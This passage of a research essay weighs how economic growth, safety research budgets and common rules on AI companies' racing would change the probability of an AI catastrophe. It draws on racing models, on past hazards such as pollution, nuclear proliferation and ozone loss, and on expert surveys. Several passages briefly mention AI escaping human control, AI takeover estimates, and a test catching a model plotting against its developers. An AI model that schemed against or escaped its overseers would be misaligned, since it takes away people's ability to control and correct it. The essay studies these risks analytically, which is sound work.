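| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
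| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 | None |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | No | None |

Gan applies the racing model to the White House Accord, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord lets every company choose its own speed, so the reward for hurrying stays the same. Making the accord's four layers compulsory by law would not change that reward.

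Audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more safety research. If every company put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would not fall further because the companies would respond to the extra safety by racing harder, raising capability research to 75 percent of their computing power and leaving none for customers. If a common rule also limited their speed, the probability would be about 4 percent. Even the fall to 54 percent is optimistic, because the accord does not require a 25 percent safety share.

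Disclosure rules could also make it harder to race in secret. According to Fudenberg and Koh, rivals need to know about unreleased models soon enough to respond. A published safety framework describes a company's plans, and an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, so neither reliably shows how far the company has advanced. The White House Accord comes closer because an outside auditor may see unreleased models, but companies don't have to publish the results. All of these rules could become part of a stronger system, since no government can enforce a speed limit without inspectors and records.

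### How rules can fail or backfire

Every company has a reason to cheat on a common rule. If all of them slow down equally, their chances of winning stay the same, so a company that secretly speeds up gains as much as before. Aschenbrenner doubts that countries could solve this problem. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his 2024 remark that an international safety treaty "seems fanciful", which he made because breaking out of one would be easy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but destabilizes the final stage, when one side could break out and win.

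Companies that agree to slow down together might also break competition law. American guidance allows some joint research and standard-setting if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, and a safety standard is easier to defend than an agreement on prices. Even so, critics of pacing worry that it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Gan's common rule takes no account of customers, who would wait more than four extra years for the most advanced AI.

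A badly targeted rule can increase risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result implies that, in a market with few companies, limiting each one's resources may take money away from safety. UChicago Harris describes a different approach, in which governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A government project that puts safety first might also encourage private companies to be more careful. Some industries may not need a rule at all. *To regulate or not* (2019) treats unsafe development and harm to society as separate questions, because taking a risk can sometimes benefit society by making a technology available sooner.

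Gan proposes slowing the race without a speed limit, by having every company publish its discoveries about capabilities immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that the common rule would set. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals would read the rest. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping human control, so it leaves out what terrorists or criminals might do with published methods.

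Domestic rules can raise the global risk when a foreign rival keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds this effect for a monthly limit on risk and for a ban on using the newest models in AI research. Both rules make the leading country's own AI safer, but they cause most of their delay late in the takeoff period, so the less careful follower can catch up when AI is most dangerous. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay over the whole period, which gives the follower less chance to catch up at the end.

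## What past dangers show about income and institutions

Models of companies racing to develop AI suggest that a common rule could greatly lower AI risk, but they can't show how often real governments adopt such rules or whether richer ones do so more readily. Governments have a long record of dealing with other dangers, including natural disasters, pollution, nuclear weapons and damage to the ozone layer. In each case, we can ask what income and institutions each contributed.

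### Deaths from natural disasters

Earthquakes and storms hit rich and poor countries alike, so differences in deaths mostly reflect how well people protect themselves. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared yearly deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries did not have fewer disasters than poor ones, but their disasters killed fewer people. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

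According to a 2003 draft of the study, a country of 100 million people has about 944 disaster deaths a year at an income of $2,000 per person and about 180 at $14,000. That is an elasticity of roughly −0.85, so a country that is 10 percent richer would have about 8 percent fewer deaths. The *Report on human cost of natural disasters* points to a smaller effect, with the average disaster killing 332 people in low-income countries and 105 in high-income ones. If the high-income countries are about twenty times as rich after adjusting for prices, 10 percent more income goes with just under 4 percent fewer deaths per disaster.

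Families with more money can buy some of this protection themselves, such as sturdier houses and cars to leave in. But dikes, storm warnings and building codes usually need a government that can raise taxes and finish large projects. Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, gives the example of the Netherlands, which began its dike-building program shortly after a new constitution created a strong central government that answered to much of the population.

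Single disasters rarely show whether income or institutions mattered more. In January 2010 an earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. The following month, an earthquake that released about 500 times as much energy killed roughly 500 people in Chile, where builders had followed a strict earthquake code for decades. But Chile was also about ten times as rich as Haiti. Making buildings safe takes both enough money to build to a code and someone to check the concrete.

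Tol lists dozens of studies of who suffers most in disasters. Poverty is the factor they most often identify, followed by bad government. Most of these studies use EM-DAT, the standard international disaster database, which includes only events that did substantial harm. It leaves out floods that good dikes held back, so it misses many of the cases where wealth or good government prevented harm.

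To get around this, Tol added readings from seismographs, wind gauges and rain gauges, which also record extreme events that hurt nobody. After an event of a given strength, deaths were less likely in richer countries and in countries that collected more tax, which Tol uses as a sign of a capable state. But when an event did kill people, it killed a larger share of the population in countries with a bigger public sector. Tol's explanation is that capable states stop the smaller disasters, so the ones that still do harm are unusually severe.

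Tol then compared each country with itself over time. Income still had an effect, but the effects of taxation and democracy disappeared. In the research on democracy, by contrast, the effect of income disappeared under the same kind of test. Tax systems and constitutions changed so little during the period that Tol's test could hardly have detected their influence. Incomes change every year, but so do many things that tend to improve along with them, such as telephones and weather forecasts, and some of the apparent effect of income may come from them.

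Disasters also slow growth, especially in poor countries where few people have insurance or savings, and this makes income look more protective than it is. A direct effect of income is still plausible, because a household can buy much of its own safety from disasters. Nobody has worked out how much of income's total effect comes through better government.

### Pollution and the role of political rights

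A few studies in Tol's review find that harm from disasters first rises with income and later falls. In *Economic Growth and the Environment*, Grossman and Krueger (1994) found the same pattern for most of the pollutants they studied in city air and river water across many countries. Pollution usually began to fall before income reached $8,000 per person. Economists named this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, and the theory that richer societies will buy enough safety from existential risk is based on it.

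Such a curve does not show why pollution falls. Grossman and Krueger suspected that the strongest link between income and falling pollution was political, with richer citizens demanding stricter rules and getting them. They doubted that a poor country with dirty air could simply wait for growth to clean it.

Torras and Boyce (1998), in *Income, inequality, and pollution*, tested a version of that idea. Pollution benefits some people, such as factory owners and buyers of cheap goods, and harms others. If governments give more weight to powerful people, and powerful people gain more from pollution, a country where power is very unequal will be dirtier than an equally rich country where it is more evenly spread. Torras and Boyce could not measure power directly, so they used income inequality, the literacy rate and a 0-to-12 score for political rights and civil liberties.

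They took Grossman and Krueger's measurements of three air pollutants and two water quality indicators from 1977 to 1991 and added the shares of each country's population with safe water and sanitation. They first estimated the effect of income with only geographical controls, then added the three measures of power. Incomes are in dollars per person, adjusted for prices.

| Indicator | Effect of income alone | After adding the measures of power |
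|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide | Rises, then falls after $3,890 | Rises, then falls after $3,360 |
| Smoke | Rises, then falls after $4,350 | Not significant |
| Heavy particles | Falls steadily | Not significant |
| Fecal bacteria in rivers | Rises, with weak signs of a later fall | Not significant |
| Oxygen in rivers | Improves steadily | Worsens up to $5,085, then improves |
| Access to safe water | Improves, with a dip at high incomes | Improves, with a longer dip |
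| Access to sanitation | Improves, with a dip at high incomes | Improves steadily |

Income thus loses its statistical significance for three of the seven indicators. An estimate can lose significance just by becoming less precise, so this is weaker evidence against income than it sounds. For fecal bacteria, the main income coefficient barely changed, from 0.000394 to 0.000389, while its margin of error about doubled. For smoke, the income terms shrank by roughly half and also became less precise. The effect disappeared only for heavy particles, where the main coefficient changed from clearly negative to slightly positive. For sulfur dioxide, the effect of income stayed about the same size.

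Political rights had large effects in poor countries (in this study, those below $5,000 per person). One extra point on the 12-point scale was associated with 5.2 fewer micrograms of sulfur dioxide per cubic meter of air, compared with an average of 33. Levels of smoke and heavy particles were also lower. By the study's estimates, a 10 percent rise in income in a country with $2,000 per person would increase sulfur dioxide by about 0.8 micrograms per cubic meter, because pollution peaks at a higher income.

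Growth might still clean the air indirectly, by bringing political rights. Gundlach and Paldam's estimate, the higher of the two in the dispute over income and democracy, implies that 10 percent more income eventually raises a country's rights by about a fiftieth of the full scale, or 0.24 points on a 12-point scale. That would remove about 1.3 micrograms, so the indirect benefit would slightly outweigh the direct harm. The estimate they criticize implies that income brings almost no extra rights, which would leave only the direct harm.

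These comparisons are flawed because the rights scores date from 1995, after all the pollution measurements. A country like Poland, which was communist for most of the period, would count as free even if its air was at its worst under the old government. Torras and Boyce also had only one score per country, so they could not compare a country before and after it gained political rights. Other differences between free countries and the rest could therefore explain part of the result. Income inequality, their third measure of power, gave contradictory results, which they attributed partly to poor data. In rich countries, the effects of rights were weaker and less consistent.

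Panayotou (1997), in *Demystifying the environmental Kuznets curve*, also found that the quality of policies and institutions matters. Good ones significantly lowered sulfur dioxide in poor countries and sped up the improvement in richer ones. Pollution still rose and then fell as incomes grew, but the curve was flatter, so a well-governed country could industrialize with much less pollution at the peak.

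The evidence for the environmental Kuznets curve is weaker than its fame suggests. Yandle, Bhattarai and Vijayaraghavan (2004), in *Environmental Kuznets Curves*, review studies that put the turning point for sulfur dioxide, the income at which pollution starts to fall, at between $3,000 and $13,000. They also describe a reanalysis that corrected errors in Grossman and Krueger's data and added observations. It still found a curve for smoke, but not for sulfur dioxide. It seems safer to rely on the broad finding that some local pollution falls as countries get richer than on any particular turning point.

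For AI, the difference between local and global pollution matters more. *The environmental Kuznets curve* (Cole, Rayner and Bates, 1997) found convincing curves only for local air pollutants. Pollutants with more global effects either kept rising with income or seemed likely to fall only at high incomes that the data could not estimate precisely. For carbon dioxide, the estimated turning point was between $22,500 and $34,700. *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern, 2015) likewise found a curve for particles in the air, but found that growth raised carbon and sulfur emissions at every level of income. People can demand that their government stop the smoke they breathe, but greater wealth gives voters much less reason to pay for a cleanup when most of the harm falls abroad.

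### Which countries sought nuclear weapons

Governments create the danger from nuclear weapons deliberately, so growth could easily make it worse by giving more of them the means to build a bomb. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, tested this with data on 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. They estimated how a country's circumstances changed its chance of taking each of three steps in a given year: seriously exploring nuclear weapons, starting a program to build them, and acquiring them.

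Countries with enough industry to support a nuclear weapons program were much more likely to move toward a bomb. Higher income also raised the chance in poor countries but lowered it in rich ones. Security had at least as clear an effect. Countries with a lasting rival or frequent military disputes were more likely to seek the bomb, while those protected by a nuclear-armed ally were less likely. Countries that traded heavily with the rest of the world were also less likely to seek it. Being a democracy made little difference.

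Capacity seems to work mainly as a threshold. A country below it can't build a bomb without enormous sacrifice, but once a country has passed it, other factors determine whether it builds one. Japan, Germany and Canada have been able to build nuclear weapons for decades and haven't, while Pakistan and North Korea built them with a small fraction of those countries' incomes. South Korea began a secret program in the 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay, and dropped it under American pressure. Its income per person has since risen more than tenfold, and it still relies on its alliance with the United States.

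President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although the world economy is about seven times as large as in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably helped limit the spread, but it is hard to say how much, because the countries that didn't want the bomb could most easily promise not to build one, and many of the treaty's members also had an ally's protection.

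Income helps explain who could offer that protection. The United States could afford to station troops in Europe and Asia for decades, and a much poorer country could not have. But the Soviet Union, with a far lower income, also wanted the treaty, because neither superpower wanted more nuclear rivals. In this case, the institutions came more from shared fear than from prosperity.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how little the pace of such an effort depends on general economic growth. The US government's first grant for uranium research, in 1940, was $6,000. By 1944, after Pearl Harbor and a British report that a bomb was feasible, spending had reached hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The American economy grew by about three quarters over the same four years. At its peak the project took only about 0.4 percent of national output, so a considerably smaller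 economy could have paid for it. Spending rose because the government became willing to devote a larger share of output to the project, mostly out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

That fear persisted even after Allied intelligence had found, by late 1944, that Germany had no serious bomb program. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost none of his colleagues did. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, although its economy was much smaller than that of the United States and the war had devastated it.

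All of this evidence concerns the spread of weapons. People worry most about nuclear war, but nuclear powers have not fought each other on a scale that would let anyone estimate how income or alliances affect the likelihood of nuclear war.

### How countries saved the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It initially required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments turned this into an almost complete ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones.

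The Montreal Protocol prevented enormous damage. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year, about as fast as the world economy. By 2065 that world had lost two thirds of the ozone it had in 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

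These figures compare a world with controls to a world without any, so they measure the effect of the treaty and the substitute chemicals together. Some controls could have come without the treaty. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and would probably have gone further by itself once the ozone hole over Antarctica became known in 1985.

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the United States $21 billion and bring about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided deaths, even if no other country joined in. With the Montreal Protocol, the benefits rose to about $3.6 trillion. Wealth raised the estimated benefits, because richer people pay more to avoid a given risk of death. But if Americans had been half as rich and had valued the avoided deaths half as highly, the benefits of acting alone would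 still have been more than thirty times the cost, so no ordinary difference in growth could have reversed the decision.

Wealth mattered more between rich and poor countries. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to a fund that would help pay for the switch away from CFCs. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion. Developing countries also got about ten extra years to make the switch, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out costly. High incomes provided the money, but countries still had to negotiate a fund to spend it on converting refrigerator factories abroad.

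Substitutes made the ban affordable, and the prospect of a ban helped to produce them. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986 as treaty talks advanced, and said that alternatives could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Customers had little reason to buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs remained legal, but once a ban was coming, DuPont stood to gain from replacing its own product. Because the ban and the substitutes each made the other more likely, it is hard to divide the credit between them, as with the law and the test described at the start.

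Before the treaty, CFC use tended to rise with income, as one would expect of chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Cole and colleagues included data for 1986 and 1990, just before and after the treaty took effect. They concluded that global pollutants had no convincing turning point unless countries had adopted a joint policy against them. Of the four dangers, this is the clearest case of an agreement reversing an effect of growth.

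### What carries over to AI

The four dangers resemble AI in different ways.

| Danger | Who suffers | Chances to learn | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | Mostly the country hit | Hundreds of events a year | Every government |
| Local pollution | Mostly people nearby | Continuous measurements | Every government |
| Nuclear weapons | Potentially everyone | Two bombs used in war, several close calls | A few dozen capable states |
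| Ozone loss | Everyone | Decades of measurements | A few chemical companies and their governments, then everyone |
| Frontier AI | Potentially everyone | Small failures, perhaps no second chance after a catastrophe | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |

The strongest evidence that income protects people comes from disasters and local pollution, the dangers least like AI. A household can buy a sturdier house or move upwind of a factory, but it can't buy protection from an AI system that escapes human control, so income can improve safety only through government. Torras and Boyce argue that rich people press less hard for clean air because they can escape to pleasant suburbs and country clubs. They couldn't escape an AI catastrophe, so they might support strict rules that they would oppose for smoke. But the people who profit most from AI are unusually powerful, and future generations,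 who have the most to lose, can't vote.

Governments can also learn from their failures with disasters and pollution. After the 2004 tsunami killed more than 200,000 people, the countries around the Indian Ocean built a warning system. The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak, but governments had time to strengthen it. Small AI failures may also teach developers and regulators a lot, but if a rule proves too weak during a takeoff of a year or two, there might be no time to fix it. Tol's result about the public sector suggests a further difficulty. If good institutions prevent most of the small accidents, there will be fewer warnings, and the accidents that still happen may be the worst ones, so a long period with few accidents would be poor evidence of safety.

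Comparisons between countries may also be misleading because the world as a whole has only one growth path. A country that gets richer can adopt safer building methods already developed elsewhere, and its growth doesn't affect the earthquakes it faces. When the whole world gets richer, dangerous technologies also arrive sooner. Comparisons of rich and poor countries leave out this effect, which is one of the main points in dispute about AI.

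Disaster deaths show how far comparisons between countries can differ from comparisons over time. The *Report on human cost of natural disasters* finds that average yearly deaths rose over the two decades to 2013, to more than 99,700 a year in the second decade, although the world had become much richer. The Indian Ocean tsunami, a cyclone in Myanmar and the earthquake in Haiti caused more than half of the deaths in that decade, but the trend was upward even without them. Deaths have fallen a great deal over the past century, so twenty years prove little. Still, anyone relying on the gap between rich and poor countries would have wrongly predicted that deaths would fall over those two decades.

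Stern's results for sulfur are more relevant to AI risk because they separate the effect of a country's own growth from the effect of changes that reach all countries at about the same time. Growth raised emissions, while the shared changes lowered them. Cleaner technology and the spread of regulation are plausible reasons for the decrease, though we can't tell from the shared trend which mattered more. AI safety research could spread in a similar way, since a method one developer publishes is available to the others whatever their countries' incomes.

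Averages over 73 or 154 countries describe a typical country, but only a few, atypical countries build frontier AI. The effects of political rights on pollution were strongest at incomes below $5,000 per person, and both the United States and China are now above that level. A policy change in either country could affect AI risk more than better government in a hundred others. Having few builders also makes a common rule easier to negotiate and check, as it did with CFCs.

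The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent, but it had two advantages that an AI agreement may lack. The first cuts in CFCs were worthwhile for the United States even if no other country made them, whereas a country that slows its AI development alone may fear handing control of the future to a rival. CFC producers could also sell a substitute that did nearly the same job. An AI company could do so only if safety research produced systems that were as useful as the dangerous ones and demonstrably safer.

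Nuclear weapons are the better guide when the threat is a rival's progress. Industry and income helped determine which countries could consider building a bomb, but rivalry and alliances explain much more about which of them did. The United States and China reached the level of industry and income needed to compete in AI some time ago, so slightly faster or slower growth in either country is unlikely to change whether it takes part in the race.

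## Comparing the sizes of the effects in one model

Earlier dangers show whether income and institutions tend to raise or lower risk, but not how much either would change AI risk. One way to estimate the size of each effect is to take a single model of AI risk, make a realistic change to one factor at a time, and record how much the probability of catastrophe changes.

Gan's model of three racing companies is well suited to comparing these effects because it includes speed, safety research and a common rule. In the model, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

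The size of each change needs justifying, because anyone can make a factor look more important by assuming a larger change in it. For growth, the change is an economy 10 percent larger, the result of a decade of growth one percentage point faster. If AI's share of output stays the same, the companies have 10 percent more computing power.

Two changes to safety research seem reasonable. Researchers could learn twice as much each month, or every company could put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5. The AI Futures Project suggests 25 percent as an eventual legal minimum, after trials at 5 to 20 percent. That would take a law as well as researchers, so it isn't a purely technical change. The increase is large, but Gan cites similar figures from others. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to align superintelligence, and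 in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

For institutions, the change is a common rule that delays AI by at most 12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a purely American rule could probably delay AI by a year at most. It thinks an international agreement could delay AI by years and potentially decades, so a rule with no limit on the delay is worth looking at too.

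### Why elasticities mislead

Elasticities compare the effects of equal percentage changes, so they seem to avoid the problem of choosing how large a change to consider in each factor. In Gan's model, 1 percent more computing power for capability research raises cumulative risk by about 0.33 percent. Increasing the share of computing power used for safety by 1 percent, from 5 percent to 5.05 percent, lowers cumulative risk by about 0.34 percent, so the two are about equally important by this measure.

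But a law could raise the safety share fivefold, whereas ten years of faster growth adds only a tenth to the economy. Elasticities also describe small changes and can be badly wrong about big ones. If the companies keep their speed and the safety share rises fivefold, the probability of catastrophe falls to 55 percent when calculated from an elasticity of −0.34, but to 46 percent in the full model. A common rule has no elasticity, because a law can't be increased by 1 percent.

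### The results

Gan does not vary economic growth, but the model's formula for the length of the takeoff period makes it easy to add. Research capacity doubles every 12 months, and progress rises with the square root of computing power. With 10 percent more computing power, the length T in months satisfies

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(1/1.1) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The right side is 2.74, so T is about 17.5 months. A decade of faster growth shortens the takeoff period by roughly half a month.

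Arriving a month sooner adds about 0.108 to cumulative risk because there is less time for safety learning, and removes 0.026 because exposure is shorter. The net increase is about 0.083 for a month, or 0.044 for half a month. The half-month change raises cumulative risk from 1.386 to 1.430, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 76 percent.

The table repeats the comparison for a starting probability of 25 percent. The growth row and the figures marked "about" are new calculations using Gan's formulas, and the other figures are Gan's.

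| Change | Starting from 75% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent more computing power | about 76.1% | about 25.7% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 44% | about 11% |
| Safety share of 25 percent, companies still racing | 53.6% | about 15% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 47% | about 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 5.8% | 3.8% |

Growth adds 0.044 to cumulative risk in the 75 percent case. The larger safety share removes 0.62, about 14 times the amount growth adds. The 12-month rule removes about 17 times that amount, and a rule with no limit removes 30 times that amount. The first two ratios are the same in the 25 percent case because every hazard shrinks in proportion. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree on the ranking if they accept the rest of the model.

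Doubling the productivity of safety research is an arbitrary assumption and perhaps too optimistic, but even the 25 percent improvement considered earlier lowers the probability to 66 percent.

The companies' computing power would have to be almost four fifths smaller to match the effect of the 25 percent safety share, and about 85 percent smaller to match that of the 12-month rule. No plausible slowdown in economic growth would reduce it by anywhere near that much, so the growth effect looks small by this measure too.

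### How far the growth figure could move

The rise to 76 percent assumes that companies go on putting half of their computing power into capability research. If they can choose again, the effect disappears. In the racing game, a company's payoff depends on the amount of computing power it puts into research, not the share. With 10 percent more computing power, each company would cut its share to 45.5 percent, which keeps the amount the same. The takeoff period would again last 18 months, the risk would stay at 75 percent, and customers would get all of the extra computing power. The companies wouldn't cut their shares if they were already racing as hard as they could, as they do in the model when there are four or five of them.

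Other assumptions make growth matter more. The half-month figure also assumes that the takeoff starts on the same date as before. If AI that automates coding arrives once computing power passes a threshold, growth makes the takeoff start earlier without changing its length. If computing power doubles every six months, the takeoff starts and ends 25 days earlier. If safety researchers learn as fast before the takeoff as during it, they lose 25 days of learning, and the probability of catastrophe rises to about 77 percent. A shift of 50 days, as in the earlier example where spending doubles every year, would raise it to about 80 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers learn less about dangerous models from the weaker ones available before the takeoff.

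A boom could also raise AI's share of output. With an elasticity of 5, a 10 percent larger economy would bring 61 percent more computing power, which would shorten the takeoff period to about 15.5 months and again raise the risk to about 80 percent. Growth could therefore add between zero and about five percentage points to the risk, depending on untested assumptions. Even five points is much less than the 21 to 31 points that the safety changes and the 12-month rule remove.

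### What the models assume about wealth

Gan's model can't settle the dispute about growth, because it gives wealth no way to improve safety. In the model, a company with twice the computing power and the same safety share learns no faster. Extra growth can therefore speed up the danger without speeding up the protection, so it can hardly help.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make nearly the opposite choice. Their planner buys more safety as society gets richer, and no part of safety takes a fixed amount of time. In their simulation, where a ten-year leap in technology raised the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, a permanent 10 percent improvement is equivalent to a leap of just under five years. It lowers cumulative risk by 0.005 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.3 points. Growth can hardly reduce the chance of survival in that simulation. The two results also cover different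 dangers, since Gan counts only loss of control during the takeoff period, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner count every existential risk from technology over all future time.

Different assumptions lead just as directly to different answers. In one version of the hazard rate in *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner assume that danger rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of danger per year. Growth is then harmful unless somebody acts. In Gan's model, if safety researchers learned nothing as time passed, faster growth would slightly lower the risk by shortening people's exposure to it. None of these papers used data to determine whether growth raises or lowers the risk.

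Gan's answer differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's over how much safety effort rises with income, which could in principle be measured. Gan's model can be used to estimate the rise needed for growth to do no harm. If the economy grew by 10 percent, the share of computing power used for safety research would have to rise from 5 to about 5.5 percent, an elasticity of about one. Total computing power would also grow by 10 percent, so safety research would get about 21 percent more computing power.

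The planner would respond much more strongly. With the simulation's numbers, a planner who already gives up 10 percent of possible consumption for safety would give up about 15 percent once technology improved by 10 percent. If AI companies raised their safety share by the same proportion, from 5 to 7.5 percent, the 10 percent larger economy would *lower* the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model from 75 to about 71 percent.

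| Safety share after the economy grows by 10 percent | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Stays at 5 percent | about 76% |
| Rises to 5.5 percent | about 75% |
| Rises to 7.5 percent, as the planner's would | about 71% |

The result would also change if safety research benefited from the amount of computing power rather than the share. If 10 percent more computing power for safety helped as much as a 10 percent larger share does, the extra learning would almost exactly cancel the harm from faster development, and growth would have almost no effect. This close balance is a coincidence of the numbers Gan chose.

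Nobody has published a good estimate of how the safety share responds to income. Anthropic's figure of about 6 percent of its research computing power covers one company in a single week, so it doesn't show how the share changes as income grows. A series of such figures would still be hard to interpret, because better models raise both companies' revenue and people's concern about safety.

The timing of safety spending is another reason not to expect a company in a hurry to act like the planner. Gan points out that societies in the growth models shift resources toward safety as they get richer, whereas the best plan for a single takeoff period spends heavily on safety at the start. Knowledge gained early makes every later model safer. A company that waited to get rich before paying for safety would do the work after most of the danger had passed.

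### How the factors combine

The effects of the changes in the first table cannot be added together. If every company adopted a 25 percent safety share and also obeyed a common rule, the combined effect would depend heavily on the rule.

| | No common rule | Rule, delay of at most 12 months | Rule, no limit on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of 5 percent | 75% | 47% | 6% |
| Safety share of 25 percent | 54% | 16% | 4% |

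Without a rule, the larger safety share lowers the risk by 21 percentage points. With the 12-month rule, it lowers the risk by 31 points, because the rule stops companies from racing harder in response and gives the larger research effort another year to work. With a rule that has no limit, it lowers the risk by only about 2 points, because that rule leaves hardly any risk to remove.

As with the contest between companies, how the credit is divided depends on the order of the changes. Together, the 12-month rule and the larger safety share lower the risk by 59 points. If the safety share comes first, it gets credit for 21 points and the rule for 38. If the rule comes first, it gets 28 and the safety share gets 31. So the rule is clearly ahead in one order and slightly behind in the other, although the companies end up doing the same things.

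Averaging over the two orders gives 33 points to the rule and 26 to the safety share. Economists call this average the Shapley value, and the two values add up to the right total. The average is less useful for making decisions, because a government should value the larger safety share at 31 points if it already expects to have the 12-month rule and at 21 if it expects no rule.

Growth interacts with the rule more simply. If regulators set the research share to delay AI by 12 months, and the companies turn out to have 10 percent more computing power, regulators can lower the share to keep the same date. If nobody updated the rule, the extra computing power would make AI arrive sooner than planned.

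### What experts expect

All of these numbers depend on the model's assumptions, so it would help to know whether experts rank the factors the same way when asked directly. Few surveys include a question close to this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the best evidence on how the speed of AI progress affects risk. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave one answer assuming slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and another assuming rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. The table gives their median answers.

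| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed on the reason: faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one this large happened.

The question concerns AI progress, and economic growth accounts for very little of that. If the slow and rapid worlds are ten years of AI progress apart, which is a guess, the 50 days gained from a decade of faster growth are 1.4 percent of the difference, or about 0.1 percentage points of the eight-point gap by 2100. The two worlds also differ in how capable AI becomes as well as how soon, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with speed. A separate survey on biological risks by the Forecasting Research Institute is consistent with this.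 In it, the median expert's estimate of the annual risk was also five times higher, 1.5 percent instead of 0.3, if language models gained certain capabilities.

The closest evidence on institutions and safety measures comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The 272 participants each rated the kinds of AI risk they knew best, from a list of 24. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each by 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

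The chance of a catastrophe from competition among developers fell by more than half, dropping 10 points to 7 percent, one of the largest declines. The chance from misaligned AI fell by 8 points, to 9 percent, and the chance from concentration of power fell less, from 18 to 11 percent. These answers are at least consistent with the idea that ordinary policies could do a lot to reduce racing.

These results only weakly support the exact ranking, though. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts vague, so one expert may have imagined safety audits and another a treaty. Risks that start high also have more room to fall, and the researchers say their design can't distinguish this effect from a belief that those risks are easier to fix. Their threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is far below extinction. The categories also overlap,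 since a rushed company might release a misaligned system. Neither this study nor the survey on AI progress covered the effects of general economic growth.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives political will a much larger role. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under the plan that needs the most political will and 75 percent when almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. That 68-point range is about as large as the effect of Gan's common rule with no limit on delay. But it is one person's judgment, and greater political will in these plans also allows more safety work, so the difference can't be credited to institutions alone. Greenblatt favors working on the plans that need less political will rather than mainly on the safest one, presumably because they are more likely to happen.

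*Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, does produce a ranking. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled general forecasters, and turned the interviews into 75 questions about coming events. They then scored each question by how much its answer would change people's forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. The scores help forecasters decide which events to watch, but they don't show what to change to reduce the risk. If a test caught a model plotting against its developers, many forecasts would change quickly, but the test would only have revealed a risk that was already there.
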